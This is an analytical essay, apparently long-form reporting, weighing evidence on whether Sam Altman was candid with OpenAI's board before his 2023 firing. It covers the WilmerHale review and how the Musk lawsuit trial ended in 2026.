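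Altman testified that he had been the fund's general partner, the party that controls it, only temporarily. He said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the role to anyone else would have had adverse tax consequences. He also said he had never received any money from the fund. This is consistent with Toner's testimony that Altman had a financial stake, because a stake can exist before it pays anything.

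Altman plausibly explains why he owned the fund, but not why the directors had to learn of his ownership from an email exchange that D'Angelo started. A temporary arrangement made for tax reasons would have been easy to disclose. OpenAI's directors knew about the fund but not who owned it, much as John Haley's directors knew that he stood to gain from a merger but allegedly did not know about the pay proposal.

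Altman's failure to tell the board that he owned the fund meets the test most clearly of all the omissions. He must have known that he owned it, and the fact mattered to directors responsible for policing conflicts of interest. Toner took part in the exchange, and Altman confirms that he held the position. His best remaining defense is that he assumed the directors already knew, perhaps because lawyers had set up the structure and he thought of it as paperwork. That would make the omission less serious, but he would still have failed to tell the board something about himself that it needed to know.

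How much the fund contributed to the firing is uncertain. Lopatto probably overstated its role when she wrote, in her live coverage of Toner's testimony, that the directors removed Altman "primarily" because he had not been entirely candid about it. Toner herself said there was "no one single cause", and the fund is not among the six incidents that the lawyer put to McCauley. TechCrunch does report, though, that McCauley spoke of the directors' concern about undisclosed potential conflicts of interest.

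An unnamed board member described another possible omission to Farrow and Marantz. In the fall of 2023, Altman was quietly recruiting people for a venture, later known as ChipCo, that would build chip factories and data centers with tens of billions of dollars from Gulf states. The board member's "understanding" was that he did this without the board's knowledge. Directors would want to know about a plan that large eventually, but it may have been too early to tell them when Altman was first talking to recruits. One anonymous recollection isn't enough to show that he deceived anyone.

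### The attempt to remove D'Angelo

In April 2023, Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a chatbot called Poe that ran on models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner was surprised by the email because the directors had recently agreed on a standard for such conflicts, under which a director had to step down if he was closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. Quora did not train any such models.

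When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner then phoned Altman, who agreed to talk to D'Angelo about how he communicated, and the matter seemed resolved. She later learned either that the conversation had never happened or that Altman had complained only about Poe's use of models from Anthropic. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

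Brockman's testimony offers a less sinister explanation. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, he said he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least partly recusing him, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. A director whose company sells a rival product has a real conflict, even if it falls short of the standard the board had set. Toner also knew only secondhand what Altman said to D'Angelo, and only D'Angelo could say much more about it. Altman may have misled her by agreeing to a conversation he did not mean to have, or he may have failed to follow through because he was busy or disliked confrontation.

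Altman was open about two other matters that troubled the directors. One was a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars that he wanted to make to Will Hurd, the former congressman, whom he expected to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it would be very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner saw the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". She may have been right, but the directors could stop the contribution because he had told them about it.

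The directors also deadlocked over whether to appoint another AI safety expert. Their candidates included the researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had stalled, and she recalled that he generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. Altman was resisting a board that wanted stronger oversight, but he wasn't deceiving it, because everyone could see that he preferred other candidates.

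### The fourth vote against Toner

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published the article that had annoyed Sutskever, which treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Altman wanted Toner off the board. According to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of the article, but McCauley had not said this. Toner described the episode at the trial, and McCauley agreed under oath that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should "obviously" go.

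McCauley's supposed opinion mattered because removing a director took four votes. Altman wanted Toner out, Brockman testified that he had supported removing her, and Sutskever said in his deposition that he had supported it at one point. McCauley would have been the fourth vote. Someone who believed she already favored removal would have had reason to think the matter nearly settled.

Altman allegedly said this to Sutskever, who was also an employee, but it concerned who should sit on the board, so Sutskever heard it as a director. It is also harder to explain as an honest mistake than the GPT-4 approvals, because Altman did not need a subordinate's report to know what McCauley had told him. The most charitable explanation is that McCauley had criticized the article and Altman exaggerated or misunderstood her criticism.

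If the directors' account is correct, Altman knowingly told a director something false about a material matter, and this is the strongest case of a deliberate falsehood. But the account depends on McCauley's memory of what she told Altman and Sutskever's memory of what Altman told him. No message from Altman containing the claim seems to be public. McCauley and Toner also had a personal stake, since Altman had allegedly misquoted McCauley to get rid of Toner.

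### A promise to resign

As he was becoming chief executive, Altman agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if the two of them thought it necessary. Farrow and Marantz revealed the agreement and report that all three men confirmed it existed. They also report that the board was alarmed when it later learned of the agreement, because Altman had in effect appointed his own "shadow board".

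The three men describe the agreement differently from their critics. Altman disputed that he had traded the promise for the job and said he became chief executive only because the others asked him to. Brockman called the arrangement informal. He said that Altman volunteered to step down if both of the others ever asked, and that he insisted over their objections for "purely altruistic" reasons.

Altman knew about the promise, and it was relevant to the board, whose most important power was to choose and dismiss the chief executive. But by November 2023, three of the six directors were parties to it, so if the others did not know, Brockman and Sutskever had also kept it from them. The promise gave Altman's colleagues another way to remove him without reducing the board's own power. The independent directors had a right to know about it, but they lost less by not knowing than they did with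 the Startup Fund. The omission was real but modestly important, and it reflects how the founders treated the board as much as it reflects Altman's honesty.

### Sue Yoon's explanation

Sue Yoon, who left the board before 2023 (not Diane Yoon, the head of human resources), described Altman more charitably to Farrow and Marantz. She said he was "not this Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself, to the point of "fecklessness", that his changing sales pitches were true. She thought he was too caught up in his self-belief to see how his actions looked to others.

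Mark Jacobstein, who worked with Altman at Loopt, Altman's first company, noticed something similar. He told Hagey that there was a "blurring" between what Altman thought he might accomplish and what he had already accomplished. In its most toxic form, he added, this leads to Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes's fraudulent start-up.

This explanation works well for the GPT-4 approvals, since someone who is sure that a panel will approve three features could easily tell his board that it already has. It works less well for the Startup Fund, because optimism wouldn't make someone forget what he owns, and it hardly works at all for McCauley's supposed opinion of Toner. If Yoon is right, Altman lied less often than his critics believe, but the board still could not rely on what he said.

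Yoon also criticized the directors, calling them "a bunch of J.V. people who've never done anything" (J.V. means junior varsity, or second-string). A more experienced board might have asked in writing about every approval and financial interest, which would have left Altman less room for honest confusion and given outsiders a better written record.

### What changed between the interviews and the oath

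In her May 2024 podcast interview, two years before the trial, Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases, outright lying to the board". She gave four examples: ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, inaccurate information about safety processes, and his campaign against her after the article. All four reappear in the 2026 testimony, and there is no sign that she or McCauley has withdrawn any of them.

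The sworn versions are more precise and in places milder. On the podcast, Toner said Altman had lied to "other board members" to push her out, but the later accounts identify only one listener, Sutskever. She had also presented the ChatGPT launch as a case of withheld information. Under oath, she said it hadn't surprised her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She said it made her think Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company, which is a complaint about his attitude and a fairer one than a charge of deceit.

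The same month, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the trial, McCauley said that governance failures at OpenAI were a reason for stronger government regulation. Both women have a policy argument that their story supports, which gives them some reason to tell the story starkly. But Toner asked for the GPT-4 paperwork long before they wrote the article.

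McCauley testified about "a culture of lying" at OpenAI in which employees copied Altman's behavior, but she introduced this with the words "as was being reported to me". Her testimony about the board was more direct. The directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said, according to Piedmont Exedra, which described her as nervous and at times halting. She told the court that they did not trust the information reaching them enough to make informed decisions.

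When lawyers pressed Toner on how the directors had reached their decision, she acknowledged that they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, pulled either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer. Personnel files and customers would probably have revealed little about what Altman told the board, but Microsoft might have been able to say when Altman learned about the release in India. Altman could have explained whether he thought the directors knew about the fund and exactly what he had heard from McCauley. His answers might have been self-serving, but the directors would have had them before voting.

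Toner's podcast interview suggests that Altman had answered at least some of the directors' earlier complaints. She said he could give an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any individual case. The directors stopped accepting these explanations because there were so many. That is a sensible reason to lose confidence in someone, but it doesn't show which explanations were false.

### What they knew before the memo arrived

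The directors had learned of most of these episodes without Sutskever's help.

| Episode | False statement or omission | Main public evidence | How and when the directors learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Omission | Testimony of Toner and Zilis | From Twitter, in Toner's case, around the launch in November 2022 |
| GPT-4 approvals | False statement | Reports of the documents Toner requested; McCauley's testimony | Toner checked after the December 2022 meeting |
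| Release in India | Omission | Testimony of McCauley and Campbell | An employee told McCauley in December 2022 |
| Startup Fund | Omission | Toner's testimony; Altman's confirmation that he held the position | D'Angelo asked about the fund by email |
| Founders' agreement | Omission | Confirmation by all three participants | No public date |
| McCauley's supposed view of Toner | False statement | Testimony of McCauley and Toner | Late October 2023 at the earliest |

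The sequence matters because the Altman memo is a weak source on many points. Sutskever had to rely on Murati for much of what he wrote, but Toner learned about the GPT-4 approvals and D'Angelo learned about the fund without her help. After the release of GPT-4, McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny", which is good evidence that she was already worried months before Sutskever sent his screenshots.

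Toner said the false report about McCauley came when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman, so it cannot have started those discussions. Because Sutskever allegedly heard the remark, he may have been the one who exposed it, but the public evidence does not show whether he did so in the memo or in conversation.

The memo's screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo gave the directors a new example from inside the company. Farrow and Marantz write that Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of what they already believed. That made them receptive to Sutskever's accusations and perhaps less inclined to check them, but it also means their own complaints about Altman's candor do not depend on whether Sutskever's memos were entirely accurate.

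## What did the WilmerHale review find, and how much weight can it bear?

In the winter after the firing, WilmerHale lawyers interviewed people on both sides of it, including members of the 2023 board and OpenAI executives, long before anyone had to testify in Musk's lawsuit. Their conclusions should be among the best evidence on whether Altman misled the board, but OpenAI has published only a short summary, which does not cover whether he told the directors the truth.

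### Two new directors choose a law firm

The directors who gave up their seats had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview from The Verge. They had good reason to want one, since a thorough report might have vindicated them without their having to expose Murati themselves.

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned and had no part in firing him, formed a special committee to oversee the review. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was not on the committee. On 8 December 2023 Taylor announced that he and Summers had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale (OpenAI, 2023).

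Taylor and Summers's independence was still open to question. Fortune (2023) wrote on the day of Altman's return that he had "secured a more favorable board". Taylor and Summers later replied that the old directors, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both descriptions can be true, because the new board was the result of a negotiation.

A bigger problem was that if WilmerHale had reported that Altman lied to the board, Taylor and Summers would have had to consider firing him again, only months after his first dismissal had nearly emptied the company. They had reason to dread that even if they felt no loyalty to him.

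Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, testified at his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But when Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked about the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" and agreed that he could not evaluate it. He did not remember the law firm's name. Neither OpenAI nor Altman's critics can fairly cite his testimony as a judgment on the investigation.

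### What the lawyers examined

OpenAI announced the end of the review on 8 March 2024, three months after it began. WilmerHale conducted "dozens of interviews" with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI did not give the exact number of interviews or list the people interviewed.

WilmerHale's assignment was to review the events around the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. The lawyers also evaluated "management and governance issues" that people had raised with the old board or that they identified themselves. That description covers the Altman memo, since Sutskever had sent it to three directors. In a joint statement on the day of the announcement, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to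 oversight should be unacceptable. WilmerHale is therefore very unlikely to have overlooked the question of candor.

The special committee, not WilmerHale, released the summary of findings. The public therefore has a client's description of its lawyers' conclusions but cannot compare it with the lawyers' own words.

### The findings, one at a time

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. Nobody disputes this, but it doesn't establish whether Altman lied, because directors can also lose trust in a chief executive they wrongly suspect of lying. Taylor made it sound milder still on a call with reporters, describing the affair as "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

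The summary is more favorable to the old directors on their public announcement of 17 November, which WilmerHale concluded "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The directors had given a lack of candor as their reason, so this finding rules out the theory that candor was a cover story. They could still have been mistaken about Altman, so the finding does not confirm that he lacked candor.

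OpenAI's defenders have relied most on the next finding, that the directors had not acted out of concern about "product safety or security", the speed of the company's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This is consistent with Toner's denial that the directors wanted to slow the company down, but harder to reconcile with McCauley's later testimony that an unreviewed release in India and Altman's misstatements about safety reviews had contributed to the firing.

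The two can be reconciled, because the directors were saying that they could not rely on what Altman told them about whether anyone had checked GPT-4's safety, not that GPT-4 was dangerous. But a reader of the summary would probably conclude that safety had nothing to do with the firing, and McCauley's sworn answers contradict that. The list covers statements to investors, customers and partners, but it omits statements to directors, which were what the old board complained about.

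WilmerHale found that the directors had believed the firing would ease "internal management challenges" and had not expected it to destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the board "acted in good faith". The published summary does not use those words, but its finding about what the directors believed is close in meaning, and it concerns their honesty rather than Altman's.

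WilmerHale criticized the directors for removing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, making "a full inquiry" or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. Later testimony supports this finding better than any other in the summary. Toner acknowledged under oath that the directors had not heard Altman's side, and Sutskever called the process rushed. Still, the directors' concerns may have been correct even if nobody investigated them properly.

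Finally, the review found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) guessed that lying to a board would mandate removal, and inferred that WilmerHale had found no evidence of lies. The inference depends on that guess. Mowshowitz, who sides with the old board, thinks that directors must consider firing a chief executive who lies to them about important things, but must fire one only if the lies were meant to control the board. Courts give directors so much latitude that it is hard to think of much conduct that would require them to fire a chief executive, so WilmerHale could have found several false statements and still reached this conclusion.

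The best-known line in the announcement, that the board had "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, expressed the board's view, not a WilmerHale finding. The special committee recommended keeping the two men, and the board agreed. Altman rejoined the board the same day, along with three new directors whom OpenAI (2024) introduced in a separate post. Gerut (2024), *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, made his return the headline.

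The new board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These would have helped with two of the old directors' difficulties, finding out who owned the Startup Fund and getting executives to speak up. But they are fairly standard measures for a board trying to restore confidence, so they are weak evidence of what the lawyers found.

### Did he tell the directors things that were untrue?

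WilmerHale was well placed to answer this. Its lawyers could have compared what Altman told the directors about GPT-4 in December 2022 with the safety panel's records. They could also have read the emails in which the directors learned that he owned the Startup Fund, and asked McCauley and Sutskever separately about the opinion about Toner that Altman allegedly misattributed to McCauley. They may have done all of this, but the summary contains no finding on any of it, for or against him.

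If the lawyers had concluded that Altman was truthful with the board, OpenAI had an obvious reason to publish that conclusion, since the charge of dishonesty had led to his firing and had not gone away. The lack of such a statement counts against him, but only slightly, because OpenAI had other reasons to be vague. Clearing him would have meant announcing that the former directors had accused him wrongly, and Toner and McCauley were likely to respond publicly. Any public statement in March 2024 also carried legal risk, because Musk had filed his first suit eight days before the announcement and a federal regulator was asking questions.

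The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices how American companies treat investors, was examining Altman's internal communications to see whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. The SEC had sent the company a subpoena in December and was seeking records from current and former officials and directors. People familiar with the inquiry told the newspaper it was a predictable response to the old board's statement that Altman had not been candid with directors.

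The SEC inquiry adds almost nothing to the evidence against Altman, because the board's accusation seems to have prompted it. No charges or settlement appear to have followed, and neither the SEC nor OpenAI seems to have announced an outcome. The SEC often closes inquiries without telling the public, so the silence probably means it found nothing it wanted to pursue. Even a formal clearance would have concerned what investors were told rather than Altman's candor with the board.

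In a finding published nine days after the Journal's story, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had not fired Altman over OpenAI's statements to investors. This does not establish that the statements were true, so it did not resolve the SEC's inquiry either.

### A review without a report

Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally and had never written a report. OODA Loop had written in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report that day, and OpenAI's critics had spent two years asking the company to release it in full.

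OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this. It describes WilmerHale briefing the special committee "several times" on its progress and conclusions, and doesn't mention a written report. The reference to the committee "reviewing the WilmerHale findings" does suggest there was something to read, so OODA Loop's version is most likely an understandable assumption.

Taylor told The New Yorker that the oral briefings had made a formal written report unnecessary. Lawyers involved in the review defended it as independent and comprehensive. Private companies sometimes keep such findings out of writing, partly because opponents in a lawsuit may try to obtain them, which was a real danger for OpenAI given Musk's threats. But OpenAI was a charity whose directors had publicly accused its chief executive of a lack of candor. WilmerHale's predecessor firm had helped produce long public reports on the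 accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, where the legal exposure was far greater.

The findings therefore exist mainly in the memories of those who heard them, and people disagree about who did. People involved in the review told Farrow and Marantz that Taylor and Summers had received the briefings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received them too, but a person with direct knowledge flatly denied it. If the denial is right, later directors have vouched for Altman based on a review whose full results they never heard. Altman may simply have been misinformed, since as the subject of the review he should not have been managing the briefings.

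Larry Summers, one of the two people who certainly heard the findings, resigned from the board in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). His resignation had nothing to do with the review, but it shows why organizations put important findings in writing, since the people who heard them may leave.

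Some of the people WilmerHale interviewed also complained to The New Yorker that the scope was too narrow. They felt that the lawyers were much more interested in the events around the firing than in Altman's longer record of honesty. This account and OpenAI's description of a wide review of management and governance may both be true, since lawyers can collect a broad set of documents and still spend most of an interview on one week in November. The complaints came from unnamed people, some of whom plainly wanted a different result, but without a report nobody can show that they are wrong.

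### Taylor and Summers reply to the former directors

Toner gave her podcast interview after the review had closed (Fortune quotes her post on the timing). She and McCauley also defended the firing in The Economist in late May 2024, and Taylor and Summers replied there within the week. Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation, as The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported, but did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI.

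Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated Mr Altman’s replacement". This goes beyond the published summary, which reports WilmerHale's finding about what had motivated the old directors but contains no judgment on whether any safety concern was serious enough to require a new chief executive.

Marcus's *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man, because the old board had complained about candor and had never claimed that an immediate safety problem forced it to act. He is right about the board's official statements. Taylor and Summers had some excuse, since Toner did complain about safety processes in her interview, but her complaint was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about those processes.

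Taylor and Summers did address candor in one sentence, writing that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported. They had seen a lot of him first-hand. But the old board had just fired him for not being forthcoming, which gave him strong reason to be candid with the new one, so their statement is decent evidence about his behavior in early 2024 but poor evidence about it in 2022 and 2023.

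Taylor and Summers also defended the ChatGPT launch as a research project, which does not contradict Toner's claim that the board heard about it from Twitter. They regretted that she "continues to revisit issues that were thoroughly examined" by WilmerHale. If the issues were thoroughly examined, Taylor and Summers knew what the lawyers had concluded about the GPT-4 approvals and the Startup Fund. They could have said publicly that Altman's statements to the old board had turned out to be true, but they wrote instead about how he had behaved since.

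## How have Altman and OpenAI answered, and what did the trial decide?

Altman denies that he is dishonest, and OpenAI has supported him since the week he returned. But he, the company and their allies have mostly addressed whether firing him was a good idea. They call the decision rushed and the directors inexperienced, and some of his defenders point to one director's ties to a competitor. All of that could be true even if the directors' complaints were accurate. Altman has seldom rebutted the complaints themselves in public, either by disputing what the directors say he told them or by showing that he had told them what they say he withheld.

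### Altman on the witness stand

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, the day after Sutskever. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes how Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged his credibility. When Molo asked whether he was trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so." Molo asked whether he always told the truth, and he admitted that he had surely failed to at some points in his life. Asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that." *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he also rejected earlier testimony that depicted him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

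Altman conceded little by admitting to some untruths over his lifetime, since nobody would have believed him if he had denied it. His denial carries a little more weight because he made it under oath. But it is his opinion of himself, and he could have given it sincerely if he had talked himself into believing his own exaggerations, as one former director thinks he did.

Molo wanted jurors to distrust Altman, and broad questions about his character suited that purpose. Narrower questions would be more useful for finding out whether he misled the directors, such as what he had seen or heard about the safety panel's decisions before he told the board about them. Apart from his explanation of the Startup Fund, the press accounts record few specific answers from him about the directors' complaints. The "misunderstandings" he regretted might describe the GPT-4 approvals, but not the fund, because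 by the directors' account he had disclosed nothing that they could have misunderstood.

Altman spent much of his testimony on Musk. He recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it, Musk said control should perhaps pass to his children. Altman also said that Musk had tried to kill the charity, "I guess twice", but the judge struck that remark from the record. This testimony was a sensible response to Musk's lawsuit, but it has no bearing on what Altman told Toner or McCauley.

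Musk's side also attacked Altman's investments. He held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the fusion start-up Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras, which have since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, according to Musk's lawyers and trial evidence cited in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). These are serious conflicts of interest, but they would support the old board's charge about his candor only if he had hidden one of the investments, or his part in a deal, from the directors. His backing of Helion was public well before 2023.

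### "I can't change my personality"

In the published accounts, Altman explained himself more fully to The New Yorker than to the jury. Farrow and Marantz describe a tense call after the firing in which the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call said that he repeatedly swore about how bad the situation was and told the directors, "I can't change my personality." A board member took him to mean that he lied to people and was not going to stop. Altman told the reporters that he did not recall the exchange, and suggested that he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force.

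Altman's critics have made too much of this remark. It comes from unnamed participants, at least one of whom had just voted to fire him, and no recording is public. Even if the quotation is exact, he might have said it because he thought his accusers had mistaken his manner for dishonesty. The remark would be stronger evidence against him if he had not tried to dispute the directors' examples, but it is unclear from the published account whether they gave him any.

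Altman told Farrow and Marantz that the criticism stemmed from his tendency, especially early in his career, to avoid conflict too much. That April, a few days after their article appeared, he wrote on his blog that he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled himself in the conflict with the old board. He also told the reporters that some people want a leader whose views never change, which he thought unrealistic in such a fast-moving field.

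Together these explanations account for much of what his colleagues complained about, including Murati's charge that he said opposite things to different people. A chief executive who hates arguments and often changes his mind will tell people contradictory things without meaning to.

But wanting to avoid conflict would be a reason for Altman to say untrue things, so it isn't evidence that he didn't. It also explains the directors' complaints less well than the executives'. Telling directors that a panel had approved features might have spared him an uncomfortable discussion, as might keeping quiet about the fund, although he has never given that as his reason for not mentioning the fund. The alleged misquotation of McCauley doesn't fit this explanation, because someone anxious to avoid a fight would not invent a colleague's support for removing another director.

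### Was the process bad enough to discredit the charge?

In a January 2025 post called "Reflections", quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #10*, Altman wrote that he "got fired by surprise on a video call" and called the episode a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. That description is generous to directors who had publicly questioned his honesty, and it shifts the argument from what he told them to how they ran the board.

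Altman's side has a strong case that the board handled his removal badly. Sutskever had barely checked his memo, the directors did not hear Altman's reply to it, and they had no explanation ready for the staff or Microsoft. A more seasoned board would probably have hired outside lawyers to investigate the allegations before it voted.

The directors' main answer is that Altman would have used his influence to stop them if they had investigated openly, and his quick return gave that fear some support. But they could still have sent him written questions about the release in India as routine board business, without telling him that his job depended on the answers. Toner had asked for the paperwork on the GPT-4 approvals in the ordinary course of her job, and received it without setting off a crisis.

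The charge of inexperience also fits D'Angelo poorly. He had been Facebook's chief technology officer and had run Quora for more than a decade. He was also the only director who voted to remove Altman and kept his seat when Altman returned. Leaving him on the board as part of the settlement would have been odd if the vote had proved the directors unfit.

Poor process makes the allegations less certain but doesn't make them false. The lack of checking mainly affects Sutskever's memo. The directors' failure to hear Altman before the vote matters more. If he had honest explanations, he lost the chance to give them while memories were fresh and the relevant emails were easy to find; if not, he avoided committing to specific answers that the directors could have checked.

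### Toner's paper and her ties to Anthropic's circle

Some of Altman's defenders suspect that Toner preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, which she was supposed to oversee. They point to her October 2023 article, her former employer and the merger talks that followed Altman's firing.

The article, "Decoding Intentions", was a long policy paper about how governments and AI companies can show that they mean what they say. Toner and her co-authors argued that promises are more believable when breaking them would hurt whoever made them. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released something similar. They thought this showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to provoke.

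The week Altman was fired, The New York Times reported that he had reproached Toner for the paper and then emailed colleagues about it. He wrote that he did not feel he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this", and that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis.

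Altman's complaint about Toner's paper was fair. A director who thinks her company is cutting corners should normally raise it with the board before publishing a comparison that favors a competitor. Sutskever, who was at odds with Altman by then, was also annoyed by the paper. Altman was entitled to ask the board to remove Toner. The paper may well have made her more willing to vote against him, since he wanted her off the board. But it cannot have led her to ask for the GPT-4 documents, because she did that about ten months earlier.

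Toner had also worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, before she moved to Georgetown. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic himself. These ties look bad, but Open Philanthropy was connected with OpenAI before Anthropic existed. It pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, the year Toner joined. Toner's past job at Open Philanthropy is a good reason to think she shared its worries about advanced AI, but it gave her no known financial interest in Anthropic.

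Fortune reported that in her 2024 interview, Toner also disputed speculation that the directors had acted because a technical breakthrough frightened them.

### The brief talks about a merger

Sutskever gave the most detailed public account of the merger talks in his 2025 deposition. He said that over the weekend after the firing there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks soon ended because, as he understood it, Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

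Press reports from November 2023 differ somewhat from Sutskever's account. Reuters, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies, and that he had declined both. Sutskever instead described a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, which Anthropic may have started. Neither Toner nor Anthropic appears to have answered his account in detail. He was present for the call, so he is a good witness to it, but he admitted that he did not know how the contact began. His account of how supportive Toner was is an impression he formed when the two of them disagreed sharply about whether OpenAI had to survive.

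Nothing in the public evidence suggests that the directors planned a merger before the firing. If they had, the talks would be damaging, because the complaint about candor might have been a pretext. But they made Murati interim chief executive on the Friday, a strange choice if they meant to hand the company to Amodei. By the weekend they faced a revolt and needed someone to run OpenAI, and Amodei had once led much of its research. It was rash to consider merging with a direct competitor under those conditions, and the idea would have horrified most of the staff.

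A preference for Anthropic cannot explain Sutskever's vote to fire Altman, which is the biggest difficulty for the theory. The three independent directors could not remove Altman without Sutskever, and he disliked Toner's paper and opposed the merger.

### OpenAI's case against Musk

OpenAI's public statements in 2025 and 2026 were mostly aimed at Musk. In April 2025 the company filed its answer to his suit together with counterclaims (OpenAI (2025)). It accused him of trying to harm the company through social media posts, legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. In August Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that these allegations were legally sufficient to proceed, according to Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*. When she sent Musk's claims to trial in January 2026, OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", as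 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported.

OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, made the same argument in his opening, telling jurors that it was too late "to gin up something to harm a competitor" (TIME (2026)). In closing, the defendants again said that Musk's real motive was to help xAI, the AI company he had launched in 2023. They added that he had done the same things he was criticizing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

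Musk had once sought control of OpenAI for himself, and he stood to gain if a court severely weakened the company. Outside the jury's presence, Gonzalez Rogers said it was ironic that Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company "in the exact space".

But it fails as an answer to the 2023 board because the accusation did not come from Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and witnessed none of the disputed conversations. The directors published their charge in November 2023, three months before he first sued. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever each had their own interests, but they formed their views of Altman independently of Musk's lawsuit.

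Axios reported that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, also testified. He knew firsthand how Altman had treated the new board and what WilmerHale's lawyers had told him. But he had not attended any of the old board's meetings, so his testimony could not replace that of someone who had. OpenAI has not published an account from D'Angelo that contradicts Toner's or McCauley's.

### What the jury decided

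The trial was not going to rule directly on whether Altman misled the directors. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before it began, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Jurors would have had to decide whether Musk's $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it and profited unfairly. Musk's lawyers used the 2023 firing only as supporting evidence. Even the dropped fraud claims concerned what Altman told Musk, not what he told the board.

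On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations, or deadline for suing, was three years, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he did not realize that anyone had betrayed the charity until late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. The defendants argued that he had donated years earlier and that OpenAI had long since spent the money. The jurors must have thought that Musk knew enough, or should have known enough, to sue much sooner.

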